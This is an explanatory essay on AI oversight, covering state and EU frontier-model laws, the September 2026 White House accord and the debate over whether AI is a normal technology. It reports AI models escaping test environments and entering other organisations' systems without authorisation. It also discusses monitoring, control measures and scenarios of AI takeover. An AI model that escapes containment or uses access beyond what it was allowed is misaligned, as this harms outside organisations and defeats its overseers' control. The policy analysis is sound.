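# Company self-regulation or mandatory government evaluation of advanced AI, and whether AI is an ordinary technology

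## Degrees of oversight, from company promises to government approval

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Developers train it on very broad data, and it can then write prose, program, translate or work through a scientific problem without separate training for each task. Few firms can afford to build one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, named models from eight developers as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

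AI companies now largely decide for themselves how to test their models and when to release them. Under this arrangement, called self-regulation, companies set, apply and check their own safety rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Mandatory government evaluation is the opposite extreme. It legally requires companies to give a public body access to a model so that it can test the model's risks, usually before release. Most rules that governments have adopted since 2023 fall between the two.

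"Most capable" is too imprecise for a statute, so legislators have defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. In California, New York and Illinois, a model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

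This measure lets a company work out in advance whether the law will cover its model. But computation is only loosely linked to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter California bill, in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, used public estimates from May 2026 and found only three models above 10²⁶: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom publish the figure.

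### From a test to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help make a weapon. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether its new model can carry out a network attack alone. Its testers copy a small firm's network onto isolated machines and hide a file on the best-protected one. They give the model a command line, tell it to fetch the file, and give it no further help. The attack takes ten steps, from finding a badly configured server to stealing an administrator's password. Because a model rarely behaves the same way twice, the testers run the task forty times and record how far each run gets. The model fetches the file in twelve runs, or 30 per cent, whereas its predecessor never got past the fourth step.

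Somebody has to decide what the 30 per cent result means. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose this company's framework treats any unaided success as grounds for extra protection. The company can add filters that block hacking requests, give the model only to a few trusted customers, or postpone the release. It can also conclude that the mock network was too easy and release the model as planned.

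In a real case similar to the invented one, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. A hostile person or state could use this capability to cause large-scale harm, but it would also help anyone trying to repair the same software, which is partly why such release decisions are hard.

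Every stage of an evaluation leaves room for judgement. Testers who give a capable model poor tools or too few attempts will get a low score, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. The threshold for concern is also a choice. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Because so much is left to discretion, it matters a lot who runs the test, who sees the score, who can stop the release, and what penalty a company faces for breaking the rules. The degrees of oversight differ on these points.

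### Voluntary promises

The lowest degree of oversight is a voluntary promise by companies. In July 2023 leading AI companies made safety pledges to the White House, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a version from that September, lists eight. The first is to have testers inside and outside the company "red-team" models, or play the attacker, in areas that include biological, chemical and cyber risks. Companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, protect the "weights" (numerical parameters) of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do. The remaining pledges concern labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on social harms, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

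Under this arrangement, the company tests its own models, with help from outside experts it selects, and publishes the safety results it thinks it responsible to disclose. Nobody else can stop a release, and because the text has no penalty clause, breaking a promise damages at most the company's reputation. Where the September text refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the same company's best existing model.

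The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In the meantime, twenty companies signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at Seoul in May 2024, and a White House accord followed in September 2026.

### Disclosure required by law

California was the first American state to write part of this into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything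 that would endanger security. The developer also sends a state emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for departing from its own. This is the main difference from 2023, when a company could ignore its own policy at no legal risk. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can still rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies still test their own models, and the law gives no official the power to halt a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. Smaller firms that train frontier models also have duties under the law, but they face no fine under it for breaching them.

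The California Legislature defined a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of three types: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a human hacker closely directs the model at every step seems to fall outside this definition, however much damage it does. New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word.

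New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, cuts the time for reporting a serious incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so the requirement creates a register of companies rather than a licensing system. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services keeps the register and can write further reporting rules, a power that California's emergency office lacks for frameworks and transparency reports.

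*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But disclosure alone gives readers of a company's report no way to check it.

### Independent audit

In an independent audit, an outside body examines a company's models or safety practices, regardless of who hires it. CSIS reports that legislators dropped a requirement for such audits from two bills. An early version of the RAISE Act included it but the signed text did not, and California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final bill. Industry opposed the requirement, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own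 homework".

Illinois kept the yearly audit in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this audit as the law's significant step beyond those of California and New York. By the time Pritzker signed the Act, the leading companies' attitude had changed, at least partly. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

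The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copies or notes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials may ask for access to the report, but they also see it with redactions.

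In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has a framework, follows it and reports truthfully under the Act. The auditor does not have to run a new test on the model. In the invented example above, the auditor would confirm that the forty runs took place and that the company acted on the score as its framework required. The auditor could also question whether the mock network was a sensible test, but would not have to. The auditor cannot stop a release. A company that skips the audit risks the same $1 million penalty, or $3 million for a later violation.

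### Government testing and government approval

At the next degree of oversight, a public body tests the model itself but has no power to block it. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to CSIS, by June 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for early government access that an executive order set up that month. Government testers see results that outsiders do not, and can tell the company what worries them. Companies can legally decline to take part, and those that do take part still decide whether to release their models.

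The European Union has gone further, with rules that span more than one degree of oversight. Its AI Act of 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ operations basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. From 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, a developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office can also place a smaller model in this group. The developer runs the first tests and may use its own staff. A voluntary code of practice explains the duties in more detail, and developers that sign it accept outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

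Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to run its own tests. *Article 92* of the Act allows this when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the source code, the weights, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators try.

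A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text. (Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives 1 per cent for refusing access, but the article has a single ceiling for all breaches.) For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in the American states.

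According to Christoph, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. The July 2026 regulation adds urgent interim measures that can keep a model off the market if the Commission finds a likely breach of the Act and a danger of serious damage. Recalling an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, would not retrieve the copies already downloaded. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so a release goes ahead unless the AI Office acts.

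Government approval before release reverses that default. The developer may not release a model until the agency has tested it or reviewed the developer's tests and given its consent, just as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has approved it. A delay at the agency therefore delays the product, and a developer that released without approval would be breaking the law even if the model never hurt anyone. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires such approval, although a bill on compulsory evaluation, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has been introduced in Congress.

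Government approval has had some unexpected supporters. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. After the Mythos release, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models with major security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June 2026 was voluntary, but a government that is alarmed enough can still find a way to block a model without an approval system. On 12 June the federal government used export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose, to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

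Supervised self-regulation has no fixed place in this order because it determines who makes the rules but not how strict they are. Under this arrangement, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules that a government agency must approve and can change. Those rules could require disclosure, audits or approval before release.

The table gives the thresholds, deadlines and penalties side by side.

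| Body and rule | Models or developers covered | Who tests or checks | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: 2023 commitments | Models more powerful than the company's own best (September text) | The company, with experts it selects | No deadline | None | July 2023 |
| California Legislature: SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | The company; outside evaluators optional | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
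| New York State Legislature: RAISE Act | Same as California | The company; outside evaluators optional | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1m, then $3m for later violations; $1,000 a day for not filing a statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois General Assembly: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | The company, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1m, then $3m for later violations; $1,000 a day for not filing a statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
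| European Commission: AI Act, general-purpose models | Basic duties from 10²³ operations; full duties from 10²⁵ or by designation | The company; the AI Office may run its own evaluation | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### What AI is, and who should test it

Arguments over these rules tend to mix the question of what kind of technology AI is with the question of who should test the models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning a general-purpose one like electricity, whose effects depend on gradual adoption and stay under human control. Others expect something with no real precedent. People who consider AI ordinary disagree about whether its makers or the government should test it, and so do people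 who consider it extraordinary.

People who agree that AI is an ordinary technology can still disagree about who should test it. A software executive may well want companies to do the testing, with lawsuits to deal with the failures. An aviation engineer could want a government examiner, because aircraft are ordinary too, and nobody may carry passengers in a new type until a regulator has certified it.

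The California Legislature treats AI as out of the ordinary, but its statute SB 53 leaves testing to the companies. The Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes, which people rarely associate with an ordinary technology such as electricity. Leaving testing to the companies is still a reasonable position, because developers know their own models best and some people would worry about a government getting early access to a dangerous one. OpenAI also described AI as powerful and unfamiliar in 2023, but it called for government licences.

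Evidence about the technology therefore settles less than either side would like. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, there is more time to build institutions, but that has no bearing on whether companies report their test results honestly. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the case for an outside examiner is much stronger, but that doesn't show that a government agency would do the job well.

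## The case for leaving testing to the companies

The case for self-regulation often starts from the claim that AI is an ordinary technology, and that governments should regulate what people do with it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, used an analogy to make this argument in June 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, Ng wrote in his newsletter *The Batch*, and nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining the motor alone. If models are like motors, examiners should test the hospital software or trading system that somebody builds with a model, rather than the model itself.

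The analogy works less well for a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Such a model needs little more than a command line to become a hacking tool, so testing the model alone covers most of the risk.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, described AI as code and computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.

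The White House took a similar position in 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, and that the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". In September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

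By then, the administration had stopped describing AI as ordinary. President Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence". Basu (2026) reported both on the same day in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. People who describe AI this way can't rely on Ng's motor analogy, or on Narayanan and Kapoor's more developed thesis that AI is a normal technology. They need other reasons to think companies are best placed to do the testing.

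The leading labs are divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for some form of outside testing. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, described an OpenAI blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Fortune (2026) reported that by July labs wanted government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. "The industry position" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since some of its firmest supporters are investors and politicians, and Amodei and Altman have asked for more outside scrutiny than it offers.

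### The accord of 29 September 2026

Self-regulation received its most official American endorsement on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives: Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, is not among them.

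The signatories had incidents to explain. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes during testing.

The text is about a page long and describes four layers of checks. First, a company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of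 these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

As under the Illinois law, the external auditor has no power to stop a release.

According to the text, companies "should implement" these layers. Some press reports overstated this. A report by the Indian news agency ANI, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), used "must" and "mandates". But at the end of the document, the signatories did go further than "should" and wrote that their companies are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

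Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it a statement of voluntary commitments. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members and did not say what powers it would have.

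The accord is still broader in one respect than the 2023 promises. The July 2023 version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, applied its model-specific pledges only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The new accord does not exempt models that only match the best available, and it covers models still in training.

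## The argument that AI is a normal technology, and the replies to it

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay by Princeton professor Narayanan and doctoral candidate Kapoor, also at Princeton, makes a much longer case for treating AI as ordinary than Ng's motor analogy does. Its argument supports more regulation than most defenders of self-regulation want. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning it into a book.

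Narayanan and Kapoor count even the internet as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they mean that current AI is a tool, and they predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, even when it is far more advanced. They also argue that people should keep control of AI, and can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Following this prescription would help make their prediction come true. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology dictates its own effects on society, so they think AI's future depends a lot on how institutions choose to treat it.

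### Why laboratory progress takes decades to spread

The essay divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use, which can require new working habits, company structures and laws.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays better than any earlier model. Someone still has to build a product that works with hospital software, and radiologists have to learn when to distrust it. Insurers and courts have to settle who pays for the scan and who is liable for a missed tumour. A better model may shorten the time it takes to build the product, but it does almost nothing to speed up court decisions.

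Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes hurt people. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of this software still used decades-old statistical methods. They argue that safety is a major reason, because nobody can anticipate every situation in which a complicated model will fail. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

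The risks of real-world testing similarly limit how fast developers can improve AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and new data, but that took more than two decades because a crash can kill. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, comes only from trials on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers rapidly increase the number of such experiments.

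None of this requires AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. The economic half of their argument is therefore hard to attack with test scores, and evidence about how people use AI is much more relevant.

### Power and control

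Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the many forecasts of superintelligence that place mice, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence and predict how far up machines will go. They think the scale is badly defined and measures the wrong thing. They care about power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans gained mostly from tools and organisations rather than better brains. On this view, AI is another tool that makes people more powerful, so the sensible comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

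They expect AI alone to far outperform such people in only a few real tasks, as it has in chess. They argue that in many areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit.

Whether AI gains power then depends on what people allow it to do. Discussions of control often focus on alignment, which means training a model to make acceptable choices by itself, and on having a human approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor see a small role for each, because alignment against misuse has proved easy to defeat and a person who has to approve thousands of actions soon approves them all.

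*AI as Normal Technology* puts more trust in methods between these two. Auditors can assess a system before and during its use, and monitoring software can call in a human when something looks wrong. The paper's other forms of control come mostly from ordinary engineering, including fail-safes, circuit breakers that cut a system off when it misbehaves, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Another is "least privilege", the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires.

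Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows why Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on the model to prevent misuse. A model that writes a polite email about an unpaid invoice lacks the information to distinguish an accountant from a thief. Access to the user's personal data would help, but it would also create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

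### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The same reasoning shapes their answer to large-scale misuse. Nonproliferation limits who has a dangerous technology, while resilience helps society withstand and recover from misuse, whoever has it. Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience at length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify keeping some products off the market.

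They point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even with that bottleneck, nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, because its basic techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to closed ones, and a cheaper way of training could still undo the effort at once.

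They also appeal to the history of computer security. After the first internet worms spread, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not ration computers. "Fuzzers", programs that bombard software with random input to find its weak points, have outperformed humans at finding them for years. Anyone can download fuzzers, and they have become mainly a defensive tool. The American government tried to restrict encryption through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

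To prevent biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. A terrorist still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them, and each requirement is an opportunity to intervene.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion but is less forgiving of people who only criticise controls. She argues that if dangerous models are going to spread, somebody has to prepare for it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what is coming and can get ready. Without early testing, much of that time would be lost.

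### The policies that follow

Narayanan and Kapoor favour legal requirements for transparency and auditing, along with safe harbours, which protect outside researchers from being sued for testing a company's models. They want public money to help defend schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as well as technology firms. They also propose early warning systems, rewards for reporting flaws outside the technology industry, and more research into how criminals actually use AI. They would encourage open-weight models because they see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself.

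They oppose limits on open-weight models and licences for developing or releasing models. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that safety does not require "pausing AI or banning open source AI". They are less critical of export controls on chips, which they call a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

Government testing falls somewhere in the middle. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rate an intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They place voluntary pre-release evaluations "relatively low" on this scale and add that such tests, if done well, could give defenders more time.

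Compulsory evaluation does well on some of the same criteria and badly on others. It would be precautionary and would burden developers instead of attackers. But it would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it as an ordinary statute, and having to hand over a model for testing restricts a company far less than being banned from releasing it. The April essay also makes reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, which is a good reason to let a public body see what models can do. The thesis is therefore compatible with mandatory testing that produces warnings, but not with government approval for each release, which the May essay presents as a step towards state control of research.

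Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with the industry position on several points. They complain that the federal government has not acted on transparency and auditing, while the accord of September 2026 left both to the companies. The accord's four layers also concern what a company does with its own models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect most protection against misuse to come from elsewhere. But they oppose licences, as the industry's defenders do, and agree with Ng that regulators should look at how people use a model.

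Others have drawn stricter conclusions from the same premise. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the cloud computing market. When railways controlled 90 per cent of coal transport, states and Congress regulated their prices. Ramzanali would apply similar tools to the cloud companies, such as requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms and, if necessary, to separate their businesses.

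According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the thesis implies that new safety laws against catastrophes from human-level AI would be premature. This reading is fair for licences and bans, but too broad if it covers disclosure and incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor support however long such AI takes to arrive.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses humans. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the essay. The group argued that even if superintelligence were impossible, the world would still face machines as capable as the brightest humans, working many times faster and available in any number of copies, a problem electricity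 never presented.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, develops the point by arguing that earlier tools helped people act on their ideas, whereas an AI system can take a short instruction and work out the rest itself. The essay also argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this shows only that institutions are slow, not that AI belongs in the same class as electricity.

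Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal. They assume familiar patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise, and in the guide they call this a very weak claim. The assumption is a sensible starting point for the economy, where AI has to pass through the same hospitals, banks and courts as earlier inventions. It is less convincing for an AI agent that acts directly on computer networks, because fewer of those institutions stand in the way.

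The dispute over intelligence is older, and the psychologist Steven Pinker restated one side of it in a 2026 open letter. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In his view, people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine.

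Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He added that mental abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have found this in humans, rats and other primates, and the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

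Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which is strong evidence that AI was not near a ceiling in 2023. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because even a brilliant model has to wait for patients to respond to a drug.

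The AI Futures Project replies that the delay may come from how inefficiently current AI learns, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months while self-driving cars took decades. If a system learned as efficiently as a human, it could learn a great deal about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT each day. This would reduce the number of experiments AI needs, but it would not shorten a five-year medical trial.

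The comparison between AI alone and people using AI has also been criticized. After the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, which for some years beat computers playing alone. By about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which fast calculation decides the result. The critic's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. A long plateau in human performance is therefore poor evidence that better performance is impossible.

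### Is ordinary control enough?

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about controlling AI in the near future. Audits and monitoring should work while AI is about as capable as a human, and could provide extra time. The group argues that the problem will later look less like computer security and more like espionage. An intelligence agency has to consider its staff's loyalties as well as its physical security because, unlike a bank's spam filter, they might be plotting against it.

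Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to prevent things from getting that far. They argue that a company would lose money on a badly controlled system, and that any system would have to perform well on unimportant tasks before anyone gave it important ones. Their critics reply that companies in a race are not this cautious. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested, and the company soon put it back online.

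The escapes from test environments that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 support both sides. The obvious remedy is better isolation and tighter access, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the escapes happened at companies with as much expertise as anyone, which makes it harder to assume that commercial incentives alone will produce good control.

Narayanan and Kapoor left military use out of the original essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious omission, since armed forces buy their most advanced AI from civilian companies, and governments may hesitate to restrain suppliers they depend on.

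### Attackers do not wait for institutions

Slow diffusion is a reason to worry less about jobs, but it gives little protection against an attack. A hospital needs a budget, a contract and staff training before it can use a new model, while a criminal can start with an account or a download. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they wrote that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how far policy can shift that balance.

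Defenders have advantages, such as access to their own source code, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion suggests that many will be slow to use them. Schools, power companies and small government offices are the sort of institutions that take years to change, and the May essay lists them among the systems at real risk. So a tool that is equally useful to attackers and defenders could still help attackers first.

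Fuzzers are also an imperfect precedent. They find flaws, but an expert still has to turn those flaws into attacks, whereas a sufficiently capable model could do both.

Resilience also depends on a government competent enough to pass legislation, provide money and get many agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that Washington is bad at this. They want to fix ordinary policymaking, because they think emergency powers over AI companies would be more burdensome and less effective. That may be right over ten years, but it leaves open what to do if a dangerous model is ready next month. Toner's buffer is more useful in that case, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to make repairs.

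The AI Futures Project doubts that making AI widely available makes society more adaptable. It suggests that a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But a few large banks can also fail together, which is the danger Narayanan and Kapoor see in relying on a single chokepoint.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI could cause a catastrophe without acting on its own, just by lowering the skill an attacker needs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that materials, equipment and practical skill remain obstacles, and that governments should strengthen them now. Both sides therefore have reason to want tests of how much a model would help an attacker.

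### AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project disagrees with the essay mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs the next generation even faster. In 2025 the group expected this to begin within two to ten years. Slow diffusion would hardly delay it, because the first users would be the AI laboratories, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

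Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's share of the research to grow gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project replied that its own forecast has no sudden jump either, only a curve that becomes extremely steep. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's power is limited largely by external needs, such as experiments, customers and permission, which a system can't remove by improving its own design.

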